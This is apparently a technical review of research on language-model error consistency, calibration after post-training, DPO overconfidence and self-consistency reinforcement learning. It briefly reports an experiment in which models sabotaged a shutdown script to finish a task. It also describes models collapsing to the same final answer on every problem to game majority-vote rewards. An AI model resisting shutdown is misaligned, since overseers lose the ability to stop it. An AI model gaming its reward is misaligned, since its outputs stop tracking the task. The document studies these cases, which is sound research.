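| Flip rate | How often a sample differs from the most common answer |
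| Lapse rate | How often the model misses a question it usually gets right |

All four were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in every family, including on GPQA. Error-incoherence was higher for the largest model in the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families.

These results are compatible. The first three measures cover right and wrong answers together, so they tend to fall as accuracy rises. They show that larger models contradict themselves less, but they don't show whether the remaining errors are random.

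The objection is weaker against the findings on reasoning length. Models were less accurate on questions that took more reasoning, so a score that rises with accuracy should have fallen on those questions, but it rose. Accuracy was also roughly constant in the comparison between longer and shorter samples for the same question.

### The authors' replies

RobertM made a similar point about shares in an earlier LessWrong critique, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent while almost never making a mistake, and a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM also argues that the results for size lean against the "Hot Mess" paper's emphasis, since Gemma 3's error-incoherence fell as the model got larger on four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

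Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that the measure describes the composition of the error, not its size. On model size, Sohl-Dickstein counted three settings, with mixed results only on the language-model benchmarks. The other two showed a clear rise, but neither measures how consistently a language model answers questions. One was the artificial optimiser, and the other was a survey in which people ranked AI models, animals, humans and organisations by intelligence and coherence. The reply predates the re-measurement by Graham and colleagues.

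Another author agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead. In their revised blog post, Hägele and colleagues describe the relationship between intelligence and error-incoherence as inconsistent, and call the effect of long tasks their most robust finding. A further critique, *The Hot Mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, accepts that finding but argues that the single score combines failures with different causes and remedies.

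### Falling bias and level counts of consistent errors

Hägele and colleagues found that bias falls as models grow, whereas Tan and colleagues found about as many consistent errors in large models as in small ones. Both can be true, because bias also includes errors that a model makes often but not always. Suppose two models each repeat a wrong answer in every sample on 100 questions. On another 200 questions, the smaller model gives the same wrong answer 70% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. The larger model does this on only 50 questions. If bias is the sum over questions of p_mode − p_gold, the probability of the most common answer minus that of the correct one, it falls from 100 + 200 × 0.6 = 220 in the smaller model to 100 + 50 × 0.6 = 130 in the larger one, even though both make 100 fully consistent errors.

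The two studies' results also agree more than their conclusions do. If random errors disappear as models grow while consistent ones remain, error-incoherence should fall, as it did on the easy MMLU questions. The trivia and science questions used by Tan and colleagues are probably more like these easy questions than the hardest ones, since they mostly require recall.

A similar explanation applies to the apparent conflict with Althoubi, who found that switching reasoning on made wrong answers more alike. Althoubi compared the wrong answers only with each other, and error-incoherence can be high even when they are identical. For example, if a model answers "Canberra" six times and "Sydney" four times, its wrong answers all match, but its error-incoherence is 1 because the most common answer is right.

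Bias doesn't fall in every setting. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) tests how well models predict the perspectives of groups of people. In its results, differences in error between models came mainly from bias. Post-training reduced variance about tenfold, while bias generally increased.

#### How systematic are newer models' errors?

Two tests of newer models report mostly systematic errors, but one provides better evidence. *MortarBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on mortgage applications, asks each question with two versions of the documents. A Mistral model was 3 times as likely to make an error on the second version if it had made one on the first. The figure was 6.8 times for GPT-5.5 and 10.7 times for a Gemini model. The paper concludes that false beliefs cause the overwhelming majority of errors.

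Differences in question difficulty could produce ratios like these without any false beliefs. Suppose a model guesses on a tenth of the questions and gets half of those wrong, and makes random slips on 2% of the rest. An error on one version is then about eight times as likely after an error on the other as after a correct answer, even though every error is random. The ratio also doesn't show whether the two wrong answers were the same.

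*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) compared wrong answers between runs of the same model. Six models that can process images had to follow a path through a picture and list eight colours in order. When two runs of the same model both failed, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% of the time for Kimi-K3, 47% for GPT-5.4 and 74% for GLM-4.6V. Unrelated guesses would almost never match, so these models make many systematic errors on this task. However, more than half of the failed pairs from GPT-5.4 and Kimi-K3 differed.

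### Ambiguity and indifference

A model's answers can vary without any of them being wrong. One of the two harmless causes Graham and colleagues describe is ambiguity, where a question has several reasonable readings and a model might choose a different one on each run. They give the example of an experiment in which models sabotaged a script that would have shut them down before they finished a task. Later work found that the sabotage largely stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority.

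The other cause is indifference. A model that must choose between two options but prefers neither may choose almost at random. In one study of cultural preferences, GPT-4o chose a neutral option in every comparison once researchers offered one. A commenter on RobertM's essay adds that varying choices can be the best strategy, as in games where a predictable player loses.

Indifference is a poor explanation for varied answers on MMLU or GPQA, where one option is supposed to be right, but it is more plausible for the safety questions. Hägele and colleagues give an example in which Sonnet 4 switched between two answers about being disconnected on almost every sample, though they chose it for its unusually high variance. For open-ended safety questions, they measured the distance between numerical representations of the answers, so differences in wording could also have raised the variance.

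#### Questions with few excuses

To exclude both causes, Graham and colleagues wrote 175 short questions with either high stakes or a clearly desirable answer. One was whether it is fine to drive home after four beers, and another was whether it is okay to keep the cash from a lost wallet and mail back the rest. Models could answer in their own words, so a model could call a question unclear every time and count as consistent. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, from GPT-4o mini to Claude Fable 5, answered each question 20 times. Claude Opus 4.8 then grouped the answers so that no one could sincerely hold answers from two different groups at once.

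The average entropy of these groups was 0.06. One contradictory answer out of 20 gives an entropy of 0.20, so the average would be 0.06 if about 30% of the questions had one such answer and the rest had none. All 20 answers were compatible on 71–94% of the questions, depending on the model.

In a smaller test, Graham and colleagues asked each of 20 factual questions in three ways. For example, they asked whether shaving makes hair grow back thicker, once neutrally, once with the user hoping for a yes, and once with the user hoping for a no. Each of the 16 models gave compatible answers across all 60 samples on at least 17 of the 20 questions.

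The researchers designed the test to detect only obvious contradictions and told the judge not to invent any, so a low score doesn't prove that a model is coherent. The questions also resemble topics that developers cover in post-training, which may favour these models. The researchers didn't score correctness, so a model that gave the same bad advice 20 times would get the best possible score.

The test did detect large differences after fine-tuning on narrow tasks. GPT-4.1 gave compatible answers all 20 times it was asked who it was, but a version fine-tuned to write insecure code gave five incompatible identities. That version's average entropy over the 175 questions was 0.89. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics also fell from 94% to 78%, so some of the contradictions may reflect a general loss of ability. Other versions contradicted themselves more than GPT-4.1 without losing mathematical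 accuracy. Mixing in an equal amount of ordinary training data restored consistency to GPT-4.1's level in two versions fine-tuned on politically slanted economics answers.

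## Comparing models before and after post-training

A base model and its post-trained version have the same size and pretraining, so comparing them shows what post-training changes. Post-training often makes the model's samples agree more. This may reflect better knowledge or reasoning, but a model's answers will also agree more if it stops giving its second choice.

### Agreement without new knowledge

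A base model predicts text best by matching frequencies. If 60% of texts continue a sentence with one word and 40% with another, the best prediction gives those words probabilities of 60% and 40%. But if reward training gives a point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong one, the model does best by always giving its most likely answer.

A hypothetical model has two candidate answers to each of 200 questions, 100 familiar and 100 obscure. Its more likely answer is right on 95 of the familiar questions and 60 of the obscure ones, and its other answer is right on the rest. Before reward training, it gives the more likely answer at matching rates, 95% of the time on each familiar question and 60% on each obscure one.

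| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement, familiar questions | 95% | 100% |
| Sampling agreement, obscure questions | 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy, familiar questions | 90.5% | 95% |
| Accuracy, obscure questions | 52% | 60% |

The model has learned no new facts, but its accuracy rises because it no longer gives its second choice. Majority voting over the original model's samples would have achieved the same accuracy. However, agreement no longer distinguishes familiar questions from obscure ones, because it is now 100% for both, and all 45 remaining errors are consistent.

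Post-training could have caused GPT-4.1's high agreement on GPQA questions that it got wrong, but Ding had no base version to compare it with. Training that rewards agreement would have this effect more directly.

### Calibration before and after

The best-known early evidence that base models are well calibrated comes from Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with lettered options. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases. But replacing one option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse.

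Kadavath and colleagues also tested models after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. These models looked badly miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed this on three evaluations. With two options, that setting turns a probability of 99% into 86%. The fix works if training has made all answers too confident to a similar degree. It can't restore a distinction that training has erased, as in the imaginary model above, and they warned that more intensive training might erase such distinctions.

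OpenAI's GPT-4 report (2023) became the standard example of a model losing calibration in post-training. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites it as evidence that this can happen even while accuracy improves. Reward models may be part of the cause. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports, from a review of earlier work, that the reward models used in RLHF often favour confident responses whether or not they are correct.

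### Why the margin has no ceiling

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common alternative that trains on pairs of responses without a separate reward model. For each prompt x, it uses a preferred response y₊ and a rejected one y₋, and compares the model being trained, π, with a frozen copy of the starting model, π₀. The margin is

m = β [ln(π(y₊|x) / π₀(y₊|x)) − ln(π(y₋|x) / π₀(y₋|x))]

where β is a constant, often 0.1. The margin measures how much further training has moved the model towards the preferred response than towards the rejected one. The loss is

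−ln σ(m) = ln(1 + e^(−m))

where σ is the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 at m = 0, 0.13 at m = 2 and 0.02 at m = 4. Its slope, −σ(−m), gets closer to zero but never reaches it, so a wider margin always lowers the loss, even when the model already prefers the right response.

This holds when every pair has a fixed winner. If 90% of raters preferred one response and 10% the other, and the data included both verdicts, the loss would be lowest at m = ln 9 ≈ 2.2. In practice, training also stops after a limited number of steps.

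The margin can grow without the preferred answer becoming more likely. If both answers start at 30% and the rejected one falls to 0.3%, the margin grows even if the preferred answer stays at 30%. The loss therefore explains why overconfidence could grow, but only experiments can show whether it does, especially on questions outside the training data.

### The Alignment Paradox

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 short factual questions from PopQA and TriviaQA. Many of the PopQA questions concern obscure people, places and works. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the token probabilities in each model's most likely output. They counted an answer as high-confidence if this mean was at least 0.95, so a three-token answer could qualify with a total probability of about 86%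 (0.95³).

The table gives results before and after post-training. The last two columns follow from the published counts.

| Model | Accuracy | High-confidence errors | Share of high-confidence answers that are right | Share of errors with high confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 52% → 42% | 97 → 1,366 | 96% → 75% | 0.9% → 11% |
| Qwen3-8B | 46% → 38% | 50 → 1,768 | 97% → 74% | 0.4% → 13% |
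| Llama-3.1-8B | 55% → 46% | 38 → 596 | 97% → 89% | 0.4% → 5% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 58% → 48% | 56 → 560 | 97% → 89% | 0.6% → 5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 51% → 43% | 104 → 2,061 | 96% → 77% | 1.0% → 16% |

After post-training, high-confidence errors increased 10- to 35-fold and made up a larger share of all errors. High-confidence answers also became less reliable. For Mistral-7B, the likelihood ratio of a high-confidence answer fell from about 22 to 4, so high confidence was still evidence of correctness, but much weaker evidence.

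After post-training, Mistral-7B made 14 times as many high-confidence errors but only 22% more errors overall, so the drop in accuracy can't explain the increase. The fixed cut-off explains part of it, because a model that is more confident about everything will have more answers above 0.95. Mistral-7B's high-confidence answers rose from 2,475 to 5,499. But a stricter cut-off didn't help much. When Huang and colleagues kept only the most confident 70% of the post-trained model's high-confidence answers, 79% were right.

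After post-training, the larger of the two Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall than the smaller one but more high-confidence errors. Its high-confidence answers were slightly more likely to be right.

#### Numbers that don't match

Some of the paper's results conflict. High-confidence errors increase 35.4-fold for Qwen3-8B in the first table but 10.0-fold in the second. For Mistral-7B, the increases are 14.1-fold and 25.9-fold. A breakdown by benchmark agrees with the second table, but accuracy in the breakdown rises after post-training instead of falling. Mistral-7B's accuracy rises from 36% to 48%, while the share of its high-confidence answers that are correct falls from 99% to 85%.

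The post-trained Mistral-7B figures in that breakdown, 47.6% accuracy and 1,630 high-confidence errors, match those the paper gives elsewhere for the model after an extra round of DPO, so one set may have the wrong label. Differences in prompts might explain some of the other conflicts. Every version shows a large increase in high-confidence errors, but the exact size of the increase is uncertain.

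Wrong answer keys are unlikely to explain the increase. Two annotators checked 500 of the high-confidence errors and confirmed that 493 were wrong answers. The results may not apply to much larger models, since the models tested have only 7 to 14 billion parameters.

#### Do the errors repeat?

Huang and colleagues took each question that a model had answered wrongly with high confidence and sampled ten more answers at temperature 0.7. The post-trained models repeated 68.4% of these errors identically. Much of this repetition follows from how the researchers chose the errors, since a high-probability answer will usually recur. They also set top-p to 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens, so a token with a probability of at least 90% is the only one left to sample.

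Higher temperatures made the answers vary more but rarely produced the right one. In a test on 1,000 of these errors, raising the temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 lowered Mistral-7B's repetition rate from 68% to 44%, but the rate at which the correct answer appeared rose only from 7% to 12%.

Huang and colleagues report that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.78 for base models and 0.51 for post-trained ones, which is barely better than guessing. They don't state whether both figures cover the same questions. In a separate test using only high-confidence answers, half right and half wrong, sampling agreement scored 0.54 for Mistral-7B and 0.52 for Qwen3-8B. If the 0.51 also covers only high-confidence answers, it is close to what we would expect, because models usually repeat such answers whether they are right or wrong. Agreement still helped identify trivia errors by two post-trained models,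 Apple's on-device model and Claude Sonnet 5, so post-training doesn't always make it useless.

#### The weights or the chat format?

To separate the effect of the new weights from that of the chat format, Huang and colleagues also gave the post-trained models plain questions. The table shows the number of high-confidence errors.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, plain question | Post-trained, chat format |
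|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| Llama-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

They conclude that the weights account for most of the increase, but these figures don't support that. Without the chat format, only 51% of the increase remained for Mistral-7B, 34% for Qwen3-8B and 15% for Llama-3-8B. The comparison is also imperfect because the base models' prompt included two worked examples and the plain question had none. Post-training may still have caused the whole increase, since that is when the models learned to respond to the chat format, but much of the increase depends on the prompt.

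#### Stage by stage

Tülu 3 is a post-trained version of Llama-3.1-8B. Its developers released a checkpoint after each stage of post-training, which consisted of supervised fine-tuning on example responses, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check.

| Stage | High-confidence answers, share of all questions | High-confidence errors | Share of high-confidence answers that are right | Entropy of the first token |
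|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 6.8% | 63 | 96% | 3.63 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 14.4% | 258 | 92% | 2.82 |
| DPO | 24.1% | 621 | 88% | 2.15 |
| Reinforcement learning | 28.5% | 852 | 87% | 1.94 |

High-confidence errors increased at every stage, so DPO can't be the only cause. The largest proportional increase came from supervised fine-tuning. High-confidence correct answers also became almost four times as common, but high-confidence errors grew faster.

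A second sequence, based on Mistral-7B, is harder to interpret. High-confidence errors fell from 186 to 13 after supervised fine-tuning, then rose to 655 after DPO. The fine-tuned model's measured confidence was lower because it answered in whole sentences, which have more words that can vary. Huang and colleagues point out that the entropy of the first token fell at both stages. But if an answer begins with "The", low entropy on that token doesn't show that the model is confident about the fact.

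#### Layer by layer

Huang and colleagues used the logit lens, which applies a model's final output step to its intermediate layers, to see which token ranked highest at each layer. In Mistral-7B, which has 32 layers, the leading token was barely ahead of the next until about layer 26, after which its lead grew sharply. The token the model eventually output took the lead permanently at layer 28.4 on average for high-confidence errors and 27.3 for high-confidence correct answers. In the base model, the figures were 27.9 and 27.2.

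The study concludes that overconfidence emerges in the last layers, but the evidence is weak because it only covers answers that ended with high confidence. A token with a probability of 95% must lead the runner-up by at least ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.9 on the study's scale, whether or not post-training caused that confidence. A better test would run the same questions through the model before and after post-training.

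Their appendix also reports much lower entropy in the post-trained model than in the base model at an earlier layer, layer 16. *DiCal* (2026) likewise links overconfidence after post-training to unusually low entropy measured across layers, so the change may not be limited to the last few layers.

When the model was confidently wrong, the correct answer often ranked low among the alternatives. In Mistral-7B, the median rank of the correct answer's first token was 42 on PopQA, compared with 6 on TriviaQA, which covers better-known facts. Even so, probes could partly distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Their AUROC at layer 31 was 0.81 for the base model and 0.80 after extra DPO for ten passes through the training data.

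#### Capping the margin

As a remedy, Huang and colleagues put a ceiling on the DPO margin:

loss = −ln σ(min(m, M)), with M = 3.8 · exp(−H / ln V)

Here H is the entropy of the starting model's first token and V is the number of possible tokens. The ceiling falls from 3.8 when the starting model is certain to 1.4 when it is completely uncertain. A pair stops affecting training once it reaches its ceiling.

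They tested this on the post-trained Mistral-7B, using 3,000 preference pairs. The model began with 1,615 high-confidence errors.

| Epochs | High-confidence errors, standard DPO | High-confidence errors, with ceiling | Accuracy, standard DPO | Accuracy, with ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,630 | 1,591 | 47.6% | 47.6% |
| 8 | 2,409 | 1,559 | 43.8% | 47.6% |
| 10 | 2,137 | 1,480 | 42.9% | 47.6% |

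The ceiling reduced high-confidence errors by 35% after eight epochs but by only 2.4% after one, so it mainly prevented the damage from repeated training on the same pairs. Even the best result, 1,480 errors, is far above the base model's 63 or 97. Among high-confidence answers, agreement was somewhat more informative with the ceiling (AUROC 0.66) than after standard DPO (0.51). The ceiling made little difference on Qwen3-8B, where standard DPO didn't widen the margin much.

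### Learning to say "I don't know"

A model can avoid a consistent error by declining to answer, but most tests don't reward this. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that training and evaluation reward guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" score 0, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists GPQA, MMLU-Pro, MATH and Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

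Kalai and colleagues propose changing how existing benchmarks score answers instead of adding new tests for false statements. If a wrong answer loses k points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right exceeds k / (1 + k). That threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

Training can teach a model to predict which questions it will answer correctly. Kadavath and colleagues sampled 30 answers to each trivia question from their 52-billion-parameter model, then trained the model to predict what share would be right. On new trivia questions, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.86 for separating questions the model usually answered correctly from the rest. The AUROC fell to 0.62 on grade-school mathematics, which wasn't in the training data.

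Post-training can also improve confidence scores. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) compares three ways of training Qwen3-4B on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning gave an AUROC of 0.88 and a calibration error of only 0.03, while the AUROC was 0.81 for reinforcement learning and 0.79 for DPO. This seems to conflict with the Tülu 3 results, where supervised fine-tuning quadrupled high-confidence errors. But the Qwen3-4B training used correct solutions to the benchmark tasks and included practice at judging answers, while Tülu 3's examples were more general-purpose.

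A prompt can sometimes elicit doubt that doesn't show in the token probabilities. Huang and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to reply "I do not know" unless it was completely confident. On a set with equal numbers of high-confidence right and wrong answers, the instruction removed 75% of the errors and 35% of the right answers, so 72% of the remaining answers were right. They rejected the method because they required any remedy to keep at least 97% of right answers. On Mistral-7B, the same instruction removed only 8% of the errors.

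#### Recent frontier models

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge without web access, penalises guessing. Its net score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, and declining to answer counts as zero. *Behold Mythos!*, a June 2026 article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 ranked first for accuracy but 15th for declining to answer rather than answering wrongly.

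Both rankings can be accurate, as two invented models show.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 70% | 30% |
| Wrong | 18% | 14% |
| Declined | 12% | 56% |
| Share of answers given that are right | 80% | 68% |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 60% | 20% |

Model A's answers are more trustworthy, but when it doesn't know something, it is more likely to give a wrong answer than to decline.

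Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, reports a net score of 0.57, so at least 57% of the model's answers were right and at most 21.5% were wrong. Mythos 5.1 declined to answer less often than its predecessor, Mythos 5, and gave more right and more wrong answers. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. If the two models otherwise answered alike, only about half of the extra answers were right. Anthropic didn't report whether the wrong answers recur when the model answers again, so these results show how often the model guesses wrongly but not how many of its errors are consistent.

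## Experiments that train models to agree with themselves

If agreement leads to truth, training a model to agree with itself should make it more accurate. Researchers have tried this since 2022, mostly on mathematics. Accuracy usually rises at first, often by a lot, but in many longer runs it later collapses while agreement keeps rising.

### Rewarding the most common answer

The most common method needs questions but no answer key. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, call their version test-time reinforcement learning, because they train the model on the test questions themselves. They repeat four steps:

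1. Sample 64 solutions to a question.
2. Take the most common final answer as the label, whether or not it is right.
3. Give a solution a reward of 1 if its answer matches the label and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Adjust the model so that rewarded solutions become more likely, then start again with the adjusted model.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out where this leads if training on one question doesn't affect the others. Their training objective also penalises the model for moving away from its previous version, and a constant β sets the strength of that penalty. The best response to the reward is then to multiply the probability of every rewarded solution by e^(1/β) and rescale the probabilities to sum to one. If the most common answer has probability p, its odds become

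p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

Suppose a model answers "Sydney" 60% of the time, "Canberra" 30% and "Melbourne" 10%, and β is 1. The probability of "Sydney" rises to 80% after one full update, 92% after two and 97% after three, while that of "Canberra" falls to 15%, 6% and 2%. Real training takes smaller steps, so the probabilities move in the same direction more slowly.

This calculation doesn't use the right answer. On each question, the probability of the answer that was most common at the start approaches 100%, so accuracy approaches the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, the same limit that voting has without any training. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) gives a similar proof. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that drawing more samples can't correct a wrong majority here, just as it can't in ordinary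 voting.

In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, a model's most common answer is right on 60, and it gives that answer 70% of the time. On the other 40, it gives its most common wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 20% of the time.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a single sample | 50% | 60% |
| Accuracy of a majority vote over many samples | 60% | 60% |
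| Average sampling agreement | 58% | 100% |
| Questions with the same wrong answer in every sample | about 0 | 40 |

As with ordinary reward training, agreement no longer distinguishes the two groups of questions.

He and colleagues checked the prediction by training a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on one problem at a time. They rewarded confidence in the whole solution instead of votes, but the theory predicts much the same result. On 22 of 25 problems, the model only became surer of the answer it already preferred. It switched from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one.

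### Gains beyond the starting vote

Normal training uses many questions at once, and the questions do affect each other. Wang and colleagues, who introduced majority voting, suggested using it to produce training data. Huang, Gu and colleagues did this in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (2022) with PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters. They sampled 32 solutions to each training question, kept those that reached the most common answer, and fine-tuned the model on them. The table shows percentage accuracy on separate test questions.

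| Benchmark | Single answer, before → after | Majority vote, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 56.5 → 73.5 | 74.4 → 82.1 |
| DROP (reading and counting) | 70.6 → 76.2 | 78.2 → 83.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 85.2 → 88.3 | 88.7 → 89.8 |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 86.4 → 93.0 | 90.0 → 94.4 |
| ANLI-A3 (logical inference) | 60.6 → 67.3 | 63.4 → 67.9 |

On GSM8K, a single answer became almost as accurate as the original vote, as the derivation predicts. But the vote also improved, by 7.7 points, so the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right on some questions. The selection method probably helped, because wrong majorities usually had less support and so contributed less training data. For example, a question with 10 solutions for a wrong answer contributed less than one with 28 solutions for a right answer.

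Zuo and colleagues found much larger gains with repeated rewards. Here is the accuracy of a single sample before and after training, in percent.

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.7 → 15.8 | 32.7 → 73.0 | 24.9 → 26.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
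| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Within each Qwen series, the larger model gained more on average. On MATH-500, the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model's original majority vote was right on only 66% of problems. After training, a single sample was right on 83%, so the model far exceeded the limit for isolated questions. *CoRE* (Mehrish and Vascon, 2026) later reported gains of similar size across seven models and five benchmarks, averaging 20.4 points from majority-vote rewards and 21.7 from a graded reward that also depends on the reasoning and the model's confidence.

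Some of this improvement probably has little to do with mathematics. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solved only 26% of the easiest MATH-500 problems but 36% of the medium ones. Its solutions to the easiest problems averaged 2,339 tokens, close to the limit of 3,072. After training, they averaged 624 tokens and 71% were correct. The untrained model had probably been writing overlong solutions or failing to state its answers properly. In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rewarded confidence instead of votes, and they also attribute most of the early gains to better instruction-following. Qwen models are also known to improve with rewards unrelated to correctness, so the Llama results are a useful check.

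#### Why wrong labels do less harm than expected

Qwen2.5-Math-7B's most common answer was initially right on only 37% of AIME 2024 problems, yet 92% of the rewards based on it matched those an answer key would have given. If the right answer is 15 and the most common answer is 12, a solution that gives 17 gets a reward of 0 under both methods. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that the most common answer made up only 17% of the samples.

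The 92% match with the answer key overstates how good the rewards were. The model was right about 13% of the time, so giving every solution a reward of 0 would have matched the key about 87% of the time. When the majority answer is wrong, every positive reward still goes to a wrong answer.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer a better explanation. All questions in a training batch change the same parameters. In their measurements, a question's own reward accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If right answers depend on shared skills, their effects point in a common direction and add up, while the effects of unrelated errors point in different directions and mostly cancel. For example, 64 equally large errors add up to 64 times one error if they point in the same direction, but only about 8 times (√64) if their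 directions are unrelated.

In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the combined update still moved the model towards the right answer on 82% of them. Wilson and colleagues also corrupted the rewards from an answer key and scored how closely the resulting update matched the direction of the original, with 1 meaning the same direction and 0 an unrelated one. Randomly reversing 20% of the rewards left the direction unchanged, with a score of 1.01 (sampling error can push the estimate above 1). Reversing the same share according to the length of the solutions reduced the score to 0.29, because those errors all pushed the model the same way.

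The researchers then trained two versions of the model on the same questions, one with majority-vote rewards and one with an answer key. After 20 steps, they tested both on MATH-500.

| Reward | Gain in single-sample accuracy | Gain in accuracy of a 64-sample vote |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 23.7 points | 2.6 points |
| Answer key | 26.2 points | 9.9 points |

Rewarding agreement gave 90% of the gain in single-sample accuracy but only about a quarter of the gain in majority-vote accuracy. Most of the improvement therefore came from the model giving its existing majority answers more reliably, as the derivation predicts. The rest exceeded the limit. Among the hardest problems, 66 started with a wrong majority answer, and 13 of those ended with a right one, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. Only 3 of the 68 that started with a right majority answer ended with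 a wrong one.

Learning across questions should help less with isolated facts. Practice on other algebra problems can correct a mistake in algebra, but knowing the capitals of France and Japan doesn't help a model learn that Australia's is Canberra. The small gains on GPQA are consistent with this, although its multiple-choice format may also be responsible.

### When agreement rises and accuracy collapses

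A model rewarded for agreeing with itself can get the maximum reward by giving the same answer to every question. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with majority-vote rewards on three sets of mathematics problems. On two of them, its peak accuracy on separate tests matched that of a model trained with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps, at 75% of the accuracy eventually reached with an answer key, and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time, and the model was now writing almost random text followed by the same final answer to every problem.

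*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives two examples from Qwen2.5-3B. When asked how much sucrose a solution needs, the model correctly worked out 68.4 grams and then gave 0 as its final answer. When asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the right formula and again answered 0. Every sample for each question gave 0, so both answers got full reward.

The derivation for isolated questions predicts that accuracy will level off at the starting vote's accuracy, but here it fell far below that limit. The model learned a habit on some questions and applied it to all of them, so learning across questions can also take accuracy below the limit. This drop is compatible with the finding that errors cancel, because Wilson and colleagues followed their training for only 20 steps. Even in that period, errors from successive steps accumulated slightly faster than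 unrelated errors would.

#### When collapse starts

He et al. compared five rewards based on agreement or confidence by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the DAPO problems. Nearly every setting eventually made the model worse. Even the most stable combination they found collapsed after about 1,000 steps.

With majority-vote rewards and 600 training steps each time, the model stayed stable when trained on 32 or 128 different questions but collapsed on 512 or more. With few questions, the model soon settles on one answer to each. Training reinforces only solutions with above-average rewards, so once all the samples agree, there is nothing left to reinforce. In a large set, there are always more questions on which the model's samples disagree, and the model can easily remove that disagreement by giving the same answer to every question.

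Stability doesn't mean that the answers are right. He and colleagues also trained on 32 questions chosen because the majority answer to nearly all of them was wrong. After 100 steps, every majority answer was wrong and the model's agreement on them was approaching 100%. Yet its accuracy on two other benchmarks improved, another sign that some of the gain comes from general habits such as finishing a solution.

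How soon a model collapses also depends on the starting model. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within 40 steps, while a supervised fine-tuned version improved for a while first. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. He et al. suggest using the time to collapse as a low-compute test of how well a model's confidence matches its correctness, though seven models from three families are limited evidence for this.

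Zhang and colleagues found an even earlier decline when they rewarded confidence directly. Base models generally improved for about 20 training steps and then got worse, in some cases ending below where they started. Words such as "but" and "wait", which often mark a model reconsidering a step, became rarer. Instruction-tuned models gained little, probably because their answers varied less to begin with. But another post-trained model, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-LLaMA-8B, rose from 52% to 69% on AIME 2024 when Zuo and colleagues trained it with majority-vote rewards, though the test has only 30 questions.

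#### What prevents it

Shafayat and colleagues tested three remedies on DAPO. One was to stop training when accuracy peaked on a small set of questions with known answers. Holding back 1% of the data was enough to stop near the best point, but the method requires some labels.

Another approach was to collect the majority answers once, from the starting model, and never update them, so that answering 0 to everything earns almost no reward. Training became much more stable and reached similar accuracy. However, Wilson and colleagues found that fixed labels, though nearly as accurate as updated ones, moved the model much less in the direction an answer key would have.

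The third remedy was to train on only the easiest third of the questions. This prevented collapse over three passes through the data and brought accuracy close to what training on the full set with an answer key achieved. It also worked without labels, when the researchers chose the questions by how strongly the model's samples agreed before training.

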